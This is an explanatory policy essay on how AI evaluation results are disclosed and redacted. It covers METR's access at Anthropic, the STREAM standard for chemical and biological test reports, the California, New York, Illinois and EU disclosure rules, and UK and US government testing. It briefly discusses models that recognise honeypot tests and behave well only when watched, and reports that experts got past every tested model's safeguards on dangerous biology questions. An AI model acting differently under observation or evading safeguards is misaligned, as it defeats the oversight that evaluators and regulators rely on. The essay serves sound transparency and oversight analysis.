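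This combination made sense for METR's purpose, because even complete access to a model's internals would not show how a company's staff use it. However, while testers can run a model and see what happens, they often have to take a company's word about its practices. METR had another source at Anthropic, where one of its researchers spent several weeks working with access to internal systems on a separate project.

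More time and access can improve an evaluation without making its public version more complete. The taxonomy's three categories do not cover the right to publish, which evaluators have to negotiate separately.

### The planned repeat and newer terms

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second edition by early December, so nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the process will still allow silent exit. METR has agreed on different terms with Anthropic for two other projects.

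Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work.

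These terms followed a dispute. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, so those evaluators have less freedom than METR.

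The other project, which began earlier, led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As in the pilot, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. But METR had an explicit right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

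ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That is a serious information hazard in a report about what speeds up AI research. The argument is also the one that best suits a company preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much concern about the hazard and commercial interest each contributed to the redactions.

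The redactions soon made it harder to debate the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord, who thought the published test scores could instead reflect progress about 1.4 times as fast. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. METR's estimate could therefore be correct even if Ord is right about the scores, but the public cannot check it from this report.

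Cotra (2026) had warned of this problem in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, arguing that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. METR's disclosure is useful because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust, but it doesn't give them the evidence.

The size of the speed-up also affects how Anthropic must handle its own reports. In August the company put it at less than a factor of two. METR got 1.97 from the company's private figures, and Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since declared in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed its threshold for automated research. The policy should therefore require an external review if Anthropic's next Risk Report is significantly redacted. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the people who can decide whether it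 is, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies that officer as McCandlish, who defended the November redactions.

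## Chemical and biological tests: what the STREAM standard asks developers to publish

Anthropic and METR decided what to redact case by case. The STREAM standard sets out in advance what a developer should disclose about tests of chemical and biological ability, and what it may withhold. These tests are probably the hardest to publish in full, because a question about a failed virology experiment, together with a good answer, teaches the reader virology. Virologists faced a similar problem in 2011 with two papers on influenza.

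McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025. The eight authors included staff from METR, Stanford University, the research organisation GovAI, and SecureBio, which builds and runs tests of this kind. They took advice from 23 experts, some at leading AI companies.

### The criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What readers should learn | Where STREAM mentions redacting or omitting sensitive material |
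|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which danger the test concerns, which scores would be worrying or reassuring, and what a typical question looks like | The sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | How many questions there are, who wrote the answer key, and how graders worked | Grading instructions; the prompt for an automated grader |
| Elicitation | 3 | Which version of the model the testers used, with which safeguards, and how they drew out its ability | Ways round the safeguards; sensitive elicitation techniques |
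| Model performance | 3 | Scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Nowhere |
| Baseline | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison | Nowhere |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, how long staff had to consider it, and who disagreed | Details of uncertainties and disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. Some apply only to human graders, others only to automated ones, and two only when there is no human baseline. A multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

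A report earns half a point on each criterion for meeting the minimum requirements, or one point for meeting the further requirements as well. For human results, the minimum is a summary figure such as the average score. Full credit also requires a measure of uncertainty and a note of any important difference between the test people took and the one the model took. A report that misses part of the minimum scores zero on that criterion, even if it meets some of the further requirements.

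McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to scrutinise only if it earns full credit throughout. This is very strict, because a report that omits only how the testers recruited their graders fails, as does one that omits nearly everything, although the half points distinguish between them. *Evaluation Cards* is looser and describes itself as a permissive standard, not a checklist.

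The information also has to be in the report itself, since few readers will look up a separate paper for every test. A developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark designers' own paper.

A high score doesn't mean that the test was good or the model is safe, because a developer that thoroughly described a poor test would also score well. The standard also covers only benchmarks. Uplift studies can come closer to measuring the real danger, but STREAM so far offers only preliminary advice on how to report them.

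### What a developer can leave out

STREAM's examples of hazardous information are details of how to acquire chemical or biological weapons or complete critical parts of an attack, and details about specific pathogens that are not widely known. Developers can also withhold other information if they reasonably believe publishing it would be against the public interest. The standard also avoids asking for proprietary methods, a concession to commercial interests that has little to do with safety.

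If the questions must stay secret, the developer should publish one with the dangerous parts blacked out and state whether it is typical of the test. The developer should also report the number of questions, the answer format, the qualifications of whoever wrote the answer key, and how humans scored. Details such as the fact that two microbiologists checked the answers would be of little use to an attacker.

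A developer can get credit under STREAM for details it withholds, but only if an outside party vouches for them. The developer must give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, say in the report that it has done so, and include a statement from that body. STREAM then treats the details as if the developer had reported them.

This is much better for readers than an unexplained gap, but its value depends on what the outside body is willing to state. A confirmation that it received the elicitation details is of very little use to readers, who need to know whether it thinks the testers tried hard enough. The developer also chooses the body, which raises the same worry as Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

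The outside party should ideally not be the organisation that designed the test. In April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week, with the biological content filters switched off. It reported publicly that the model was at or near the top on its knowledge tests and scored above all the human experts. SecureBio follows published principles that expand on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Because it knows the questions, it can interpret the scores better than most outsiders could, but someone else would be better placed to judge whether the questions are good.

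### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by three of STREAM's authors, applies the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were published before STREAM, so the developers could not have been trying to meet it. The reports were also among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably make reporting across the industry look better than it was.

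Of the 23 criteria in the summary, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, including eight that were met fully. No report met the other seven even partly. Descriptions of individual tests scored considerably lower. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test but only eight of 22 for another. The best result for any test in the Claude report was 11 of 23, and in the Gemini report it was five of 19.

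Such grading involves judgement. Two analysts assessed most tests separately, then settled disagreements with the third author, though only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The authors also invited the companies to object. The sample is small and more than a year old, so it is better evidence about why developers leave things out than about how good their reports are now.

Safety could explain two of the most notable omissions. None of the reports printed a sample question, and none described elicitation in enough detail.

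If a sample question is unsafe to publish in full, developers should redact it rather than publish nothing. OpenAI had already done this in a 2024 study of biological threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers also recommends publishing one question with the hazardous parts removed. Without an example, it can be hard to tell what a test measures. The Claude report included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", but readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a sequence of steps.

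Safety does not explain most of the other gaps well. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. Some descriptions lacked basic facts, such as the number of questions, that the developer could have copied from the benchmark's original paper. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to publish human results and thinks doing so is unlikely to increase the risk.

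STREAM accepts that a developer may have no human results to publish, because a human comparison can be too expensive or export controls may restrict who can take the test. The developer then has to explain why and provide another comparison.

None of the reports clearly set out which results would have led to a higher risk rating, either. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a rule. That is a fair reason to keep some discretion, but a developer can publish an indicative list of results that would worry it and still change its mind later, as long as it explains why.

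### The Virology Capabilities Test

All three reports included the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reported that 57 expert virologists helped develop it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, the test has 322 questions, many requiring practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Human experts averaged 22.1%, while o3 scored 43.8%.

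Readers can learn a good deal from those two scores without seeing the questions. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models ten times each on several biology tests. On a text-only part of the VCT, the best score rose more than fourfold from the models of late 2022 to those of April 2025. That increase is strong evidence of rapid progress, and publishing it gives an attacker no instructions.

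The scores are easy to misread, though, if a report leaves out harmless details of the method. The o3 report used a version of the VCT in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on that version, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models in the format it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The single-answer version may have been too easy to separate them.

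A reader who didn't know about the two formats could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the original figures. It would be unfair to call the figures misleading, though, because OpenAI had disclosed the format and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

The format also makes it harder to compare models with people. Reed and colleagues redrew Google's chart with expert scores to show how much a human baseline helps. On the VCT, however, the experts took a harder version than Gemini did, as stated in the caption, so the chart makes Gemini look stronger against them than it should.

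The reports also differed in what they left out. Google gave confidence intervals for its VCT results but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. If either kind of figure were hazardous, at least one developer would have been wrong to publish it, so the omissions seem far more likely to have come from the lack of a checklist than from concern about hazards.

The number of questions also varies. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of 279 questions because they need images, and puts the expert score at 21.1%. The remaining 107 questions come from a total that differs from the 322 announced in 2025, so the report's result may not be comparable with earlier ones. STREAM therefore gives full credit for a shortened test only if the report states the original length and how the testers chose the subset.

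### One test at four levels of detail

A harmless example shows what each further disclosure adds. Suppose a developer uses 200 multiple-choice questions to test whether its model can work out why a loaf of sourdough has gone wrong. Professional bakers average 62%, and the model answers 132 correctly, or 66%.

The developer decided beforehand that the model would count as expert-level only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay above the bakers' average. The interval allows for the luck involved in using only 200 questions:

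0.66 ± 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 ÷ 200) = 0.66 ± 0.066

The model's score therefore has an interval of about 59% to 73%. The lower end is below 62%, so the model has not crossed the threshold.

| Level of detail | What the developer publishes | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Not crossed" | Whether the developer's precautions match its own policy for that result |
| Score band | "Between 60% and 70%" | Roughly how the model compares with others that took the same test |
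| Exact score in context | 66%, with an interval of 59% to 73%; 200 questions; bakers average 62%; the threshold rule | The arithmetic, whether the developer followed its rule, and how close the model is to the experts |
| Full items and transcripts | Every question, the answer key, and everything the model wrote | Whether the questions suit the purpose, the key is correct and the marking was fair |

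Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, propose the first level as a minimum and suggest that companies consider publishing raw scores as well. In this example, the exact score shows that the model did slightly better than the average baker and missed the threshold because of statistical uncertainty. A reader who saw only "not crossed" might think the model was well short of a professional baker. The score band helps little more, because it includes scores on both sides of the bakers' 62%.

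Suppose the transcripts show that the model hit a length limit on 24 questions before choosing an answer, and the grader marked all 24 wrong. On the 176 questions it finished, the model got 132 right, or 75%, with an interval of about 69% to 81%. If it would have done equally well on the other 24, it has crossed the threshold, and the published conclusion is wrong. The unfinished questions may have been harder, so the developer should rerun the test with a higher limit.

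Of the four levels, only the fourth, publishing everything, reveals this mistake, but it would also spoil the test and could be dangerous if the subject were virology. The mistake could be found with less disclosure. STREAM already asks developers to report the limits they placed on the model, and they could add that 24 answers had hit one of those limits. An outside reader could also check the transcripts in private and publish the number.

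### Whether a score helps an attacker choose a model

One could object that even a bare score is hazardous, because an attacker could use it to choose a model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this kind of problem an attention hazard.

The objection has some force, but it isn't a reason to publish vague scores instead of exact ones. An attacker who reads that a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons already knows that it is worth trying. The difference between 66% and 70% is of little further use to the attacker, but it can matter a great deal to someone checking the developer's conclusion. To keep this hint from attackers, a developer would have to hide the conclusion too, and then the public wouldn't know about the danger. Outsiders can also run their own tests on models already on sale, as Justen did.

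A high score also doesn't show whether a model will comply with a dangerous request. Bowen and colleagues tested four older models on chemistry questions that were related to weapons but mild enough not to trigger refusals. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 less than 15% of the time. An attacker could not have predicted that difference from the first scores.

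The second result, however, would have helped an attacker, and Bowen and colleagues want companies to publish both kinds of result. The objection is therefore stronger against detailed reports of weak safeguards than against capability scores. It is reasonable for a developer to fix a weakness before describing it. A developer largely loses that option after releasing an open-weight model, because anyone can download and modify it, so it needs to fix the weakness before launch.

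More generally, readers mostly need to know about the method, and little of that is dangerous. STREAM mentions redacting or omitting sensitive material in only six of its 28 criteria. A developer can publish the number of questions, the human scores, the uncertainty and the reasoning behind its conclusion without revealing how to grow a virus.

The reply is weaker for elicitation, because the method itself may help an attacker. STREAM's minimum includes a brief account of the prompts, tools and other techniques that the testers used. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving the number of hours spent instead, but readers can't judge from that number whether the testers spent those hours well. If a developer concludes that its model lacks a dangerous ability and withholds the elicitation details, it should have an outside expert read them and state publicly whether the testers made a serious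 attempt to find that ability.

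## Laws in California, New York and the European Union: a public text and a fuller file for the regulator

Developers can ignore STREAM, and Anthropic can change its own redaction rules at any time, but developers have less choice about the law. California has required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments since January 2026, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law with annual audits from 2028. In the European Union (EU), a code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence.

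All four regimes let developers redact what they publish. The regulator receives the full text only under the EU code; the three American laws normally leave it with the developer.

### California: a published summary and a file the developer keeps

California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, lists two main documents that these companies must publish. One is a framework describing how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The other is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, due by the time the model is released. A company that releases a model only to selected customers must still publish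 a report, unless the release is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

A large developer's transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card containing this information is enough. The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the general approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

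The developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years but doesn't have to send it to anyone.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

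The word "summaries" makes the redaction rule much weaker than it looks. A developer that runs 40 cybersecurity tests can report them in one paragraph, leaving out nearly all the evidence without redacting anything. The rule then doesn't require it to describe what it left out, give a reason, or keep the missing details. For the same reason, Anthropic's voluntary redaction rules would not have caught its misleading summary of a staff survey.

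SB 53's main protection against a bad summary is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the penalty clause mentions only large ones. The law also protects employees who work on these risks, who are the most likely to notice a misleading summary, if they report a violation to the Attorney General.

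### New York and Illinois: the full text for the state, then for an auditor

New York nearly gave its officials the full text of developers' safety protocols. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, required large developers to make them available unredacted to the state's homeland security division and Attorney General. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes this rule and a requirement for an annual independent audit, with a redacted summary for the public.

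Neither rule is in the final law. On 27 March 2026, the governor signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The bill text from the New York State Senate (2026) replaces the original article with one that closely follows SB 53, including the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year retention rule. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final law omits third-party audits.

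New York is still somewhat stricter than California. Developers must describe their frameworks "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services must approve any reporting schedule other than a quarterly one. The office can also make rules (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), and might be able to use this power to specify how informative the description of a redaction must be. According to BillTrack50, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

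Illinois's SB 315 copies California's redaction rule, but from 2028 it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, take no copies and keep the contents confidential. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

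The auditor has to report whether the developer substantially complied with the law's publication requirements, but doesn't have to say whether the model is safe. The publication requirements include bans on misleading statements and unnecessary redactions, so the auditor could conclude that the developer had hidden a test result without a good reason.

Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also send the state the redacted copy, and officials who ask to see the report get access only "with redactions". The outside auditor, whom the developer hires and pays, therefore sees the full text, while state officials see roughly what the public does. The law also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, although it never requires the developer to provide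 one.

### The European code: a fuller file and a weaker promise to the public

The EU's Code of Practice binds only the developers that sign it, and others must show in another way that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory writes a model report for the AI Office, the EU body that supervises the most capable models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Oscar Delaney and colleagues, lists some of what the developer must provide: how people have used the model and are likely to use it (including to develop other models), a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, and a description of all security measures.

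Under the code, a developer should send the AI Office its model report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report and take up to 15 more working days to send the full one. The developer may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it.

The public is entitled to less information. Signatories have to publish a summary of the model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They can remove material that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Under the code, they don't have to describe what they removed, and the AI Office doesn't have to tell the public whether the missing material matters.

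A developer that sells the same model in California and Europe has to satisfy both regimes. It must publish a summary under California law and, under the EU code, give a regulator the evidence behind that summary.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later | Already in use |
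| Public text about a model | Summary of risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of the model report, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline | Release of the model | Release of the model | Release; 30 days after the developer receives the audit report | None fixed for the public summary |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same | Same | Effectiveness of safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
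| Must the developer describe redactions? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No |
| Who has the full text? | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years | The developer, for five years; the auditor can read it | The developer and the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

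The American laws penalize false or misleading public statements, while the AI Act's fines cover misleading answers to official requests for information, among other breaches. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce that state's law.

### What each reader learns about a cyberattack finding

Suppose a large developer is already using a new model internally. On 14 February 2028, its testers find that the model can help break into a simulated electricity company and shut down its control systems. The developer plans to release the model everywhere on 3 April.

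Under the American laws, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. A finding that the model could greatly help a human hacker run an attack therefore falls outside this part of the definition, even if the attack could black out a country. The developer could leave that finding out of its transparency report unless the developer had promised in its own framework to include it.

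This gap is strange because skilled criminals with better tools are the more familiar danger. The same laws do count expert-level assistance with a biological or chemical weapon. The EU code avoids the gap by covering cyberattacks that a model enables as well as those it conducts alone.

Now suppose the model carries out the whole attack by itself in six of ten attempts, and the developer concludes that a real attack of this kind could cause more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose also that the developer sends its quarterly summaries on 31 March and that the Illinois auditor delivers a report on 1 December.

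| | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 3 April: a summary of the assessment and its result | 31 March: a confidential summary of the risk from internal use | None required |
| New York | 3 April: the same | 31 March: the same | None required |
| Illinois | 3 April: the same; by 31 December: the redacted audit report | 31 March: the same; by 31 December: the redacted audit report | Before 1 December: the unredacted text |
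| EU | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce the risk; no fixed date | 3 April: the model report, or an interim one with the rest up to 15 working days later | No annual audit |

The company doesn't have to tell anyone outside it about the discovery for 46 days. Developers must report critical safety incidents much sooner, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but an alarming test result isn't an incident unless something else happens, such as actual harm or a model deceiving its developer outside a test. If the testers had made the discovery on 1 April, the next quarterly summary wouldn't have been due until the end of June, almost three months after the launch.

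The public summary on 3 April might state that the model can conduct some cyberattacks alone and that safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Readers might not learn that the model succeeded in six of ten attempts, how hard the testers had tried, or whether the safeguards were active. The AI Office should be able to find this out from the model report or by asking. The Illinois auditor could too, but the public would read only the auditor's opinion on compliance, almost nine months after the launch.

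If the developer decided the model was too dangerous to release, it would not have to publish a transparency report. The three states would still receive their confidential summaries. The EU's position is less clear. Delaney and colleagues note that the AI Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use.

### A confidential annex and explained omissions

The laws leave developers to decide what an internal-use summary should contain. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues published a template designed to suit California, New York and the EU. It separates the danger that a model misbehaves on its own initiative from the danger that an employee or contractor steals or misuses a model. For both, the developer should present evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

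For insiders, this evidence includes how many people have each level of access, how the company vets them, what security violations it has recorded and how it monitors staff. Because such details could help a malicious employee, Delaney and colleagues want developers to put them in a confidential annex for the regulator. The annex would be separate from the material on model misbehaviour, which they consider more suitable for a public summary. The public would not see most of the evidence about whether a company can protect its models from its own staff, but a developer could at least disclose that the annex exists and which topics it covers.

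Under the template, a developer that leaves out a recommended kind of evidence altogether should also explain why it would have added little. Delaney and colleagues cite METR's GPT-5 evaluation, in which METR explained that certain sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited ability to act alone. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether an omission was a sensible decision or a gap in the assessment. This would be a useful addition to the state laws, which require developers to explain redactions but not evidence omitted from a summary.

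Delaney and colleagues add that developers should consider AI systems as possible readers when deciding what to redact. They think it is generally easier to control what an AI system reads than what a person reads, since developers choose its training data and much of what it sees in use. But a published report could end up in a later model's training data, or a model with internet access could find it.

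This matters most for honeypots, staged situations in which a model appears to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. A model that has read a detailed description of one may recognise the next as a test and behave well only for that reason. But Delaney and colleagues place honeypots and monitoring in the part of the report they consider safer to make public. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of honeypot tests and their results but keep the scenarios private, as with virology questions.

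Under the template, some disclosures would also come earlier. When a new finding seriously undermines the argument that internal use is safe, the developer should send the regulator a full update within 14 days. In the example above, officials would have heard about the cyberattack finding by 28 February, more than a month before the launch.

### The record under SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and there is little evidence about its redaction rule. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines how California should put the law into practice. The summary of the study, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, has no figures on how often developers redact, how well they justify their redactions, or how many officials read the confidential filings.

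The law doesn't require anyone to count redactions. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on safety incidents, and the Attorney General must publish one on reports from employees. Neither report has to cover redactions, and developers don't have to notify the state when they make one. Researchers could count the redactions described in published reports, but they could not judge from outside whether each one was necessary. The count would also miss anything that developers left out of their summaries rather than redacted.

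It is similarly hard to know whether the state can make use of what it receives. New York will charge large developers to cover the cost of its office, and Illinois will charge them a filing fee. SB 53 contains no such charge. One member of the Carnegie writing group has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has hired at least one person who knows the subject. (Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.)

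Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own practices and government bodies check their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify those claims, and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The text of the law supports this criticism on redactions, because it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the unredacted version. The Attorney General would presumably need some reason to suspect a company before trying to obtain it. The Carnegie study accepts that California needs to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

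State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness. He also predicted that audit requirements could return under California's next governor (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026).

### Trade secrets as a reason to redact

Trade secrets are the most disputed ground for redaction. Developers have a serious argument for protecting them, since information stops being a trade secret once it becomes public, and a company cannot undo a mistaken disclosure. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* reports that developers raised a similar concern about AB 2013, a separate California law that requires summaries of training data. They worried that detailed disclosures would let competitors reverse-engineer their training strategies. Forced publication could then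 hurt the company that had spent the most on developing a good method.

The argument applies less well to evaluation reports. Training data is used to make a model, but a test score describes what the finished model can do, and a competitor learns little about how to build it from the number of test questions or the scores of human experts. The argument still applies to some important evidence, such as Anthropic's estimate of effective compute for Claude Opus 4 and the private data behind METR's October assessment.

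The California and New York laws let a developer make redactions necessary to protect a trade secret, without requiring anyone to weigh the public's need for the information. A developer could therefore remove the most important evidence for its safety claim and still comply, as long as the evidence was a genuine trade secret and what remained was not misleading. A company with an embarrassing result also has an incentive to describe it as commercially sensitive.

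But most of the developers' argument is about competitors, and it doesn't justify keeping the full text from a regulator. Delaney and colleagues think that where a regulator has the legal authority, a company should not withhold important safety information from it on grounds of confidentiality alone. A developer could reply that government offices leak and that hackers would target a collection of every leading company's secrets. This is a fair reason to let officials read sensitive passages on the company's premises, as Illinois allows for auditors, but not to deny them the right to read those passages at all.

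At least one leading developer seems willing to accept that kind of access. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and called it one of the country's strongest frontier AI safety laws, even though the law will require OpenAI to show unredacted documents to an outsider every year.

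## Government testers that publish part or none of their work

The laws in California, New York and the European Union mostly concern what developers must disclose. Governments also test models themselves and must then decide how much to tell the public. The British government publishes many of its results, but often without naming the models. The American government has kept even the rules of its review secret.

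### What the UK institute publishes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government organisation founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous capabilities, sometimes before release. It publishes some results for individual models and others only as trends. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines two years of results from more than 30 systems released between 2022 and October 2025.

| Subject | What the institute gives | What it withholds | Reason it states |
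|---|---|---|---|
| Models | How many it tested, and when developers released them | Comparisons of named models or developers | The report is about broad trends |
| Biology and chemistry | Topics, number of questions, experts' scores, models' scores relative to experts | Details of high-risk tasks | To prevent misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Levels of difficulty, success rates, how long the tasks would take a person | Details of high-risk tasks | To prevent misuse |
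| Elicitation | Time spent, kinds of changes made, gain in score | The exact prompts | None |
| Safeguards | How long experts took to get round them | The attacks, and which models they worked on | None |

Readers still get a lot of evidence, none of which would help anyone make a weapon. On a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38%. By 2025 the best model's score was about 60% higher than theirs, or roughly 61% (0.38 × 1.6). The institute also says it normally ran each task ten times per model.

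The account of elicitation is especially useful because developers often find elicitation details hard to publish. The institute spent two weeks improving the software around one model for cyberattack tasks. It changed the model's tools, instructions and handling of long tasks, and the success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. Reporting the work this way is better than publishing only the hours spent, as the Frontier Model Forum had suggested, because it also shows readers how much difference the work made and gives attackers little they can copy.

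The omission of developers' names is a bigger problem. The institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested, but some were much harder to break than others. With one model, an expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get answers to dangerous biology questions. With another, released six months later, this took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new method. Because readers can't tell which developer had the weaker safeguards, a company choosing a model to buy can't use the result, and that developer avoids embarrassment.

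The institute's only stated reason for leaving out model names is that the report is meant to show trends. There is also a decent safety reason, since naming a badly protected model would point attackers to it. Except for open-weight models, that reason would no longer apply once the developer had fixed the weakness, and the institute could then publish the name.

### The American framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the order gave federal agencies 60 days to produce a classified set of benchmarks for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". They also had to produce a voluntary framework for reviewing those models before release, which the order did not designate as classified. Under the framework, a developer would give the government up to 30 days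 of exclusive access to a covered model. "Trusted partners" could then use the model before everyone else.

The White House finished the framework on time. An official told reporters on 3 August that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

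The order states that the framework is not a licensing requirement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026).

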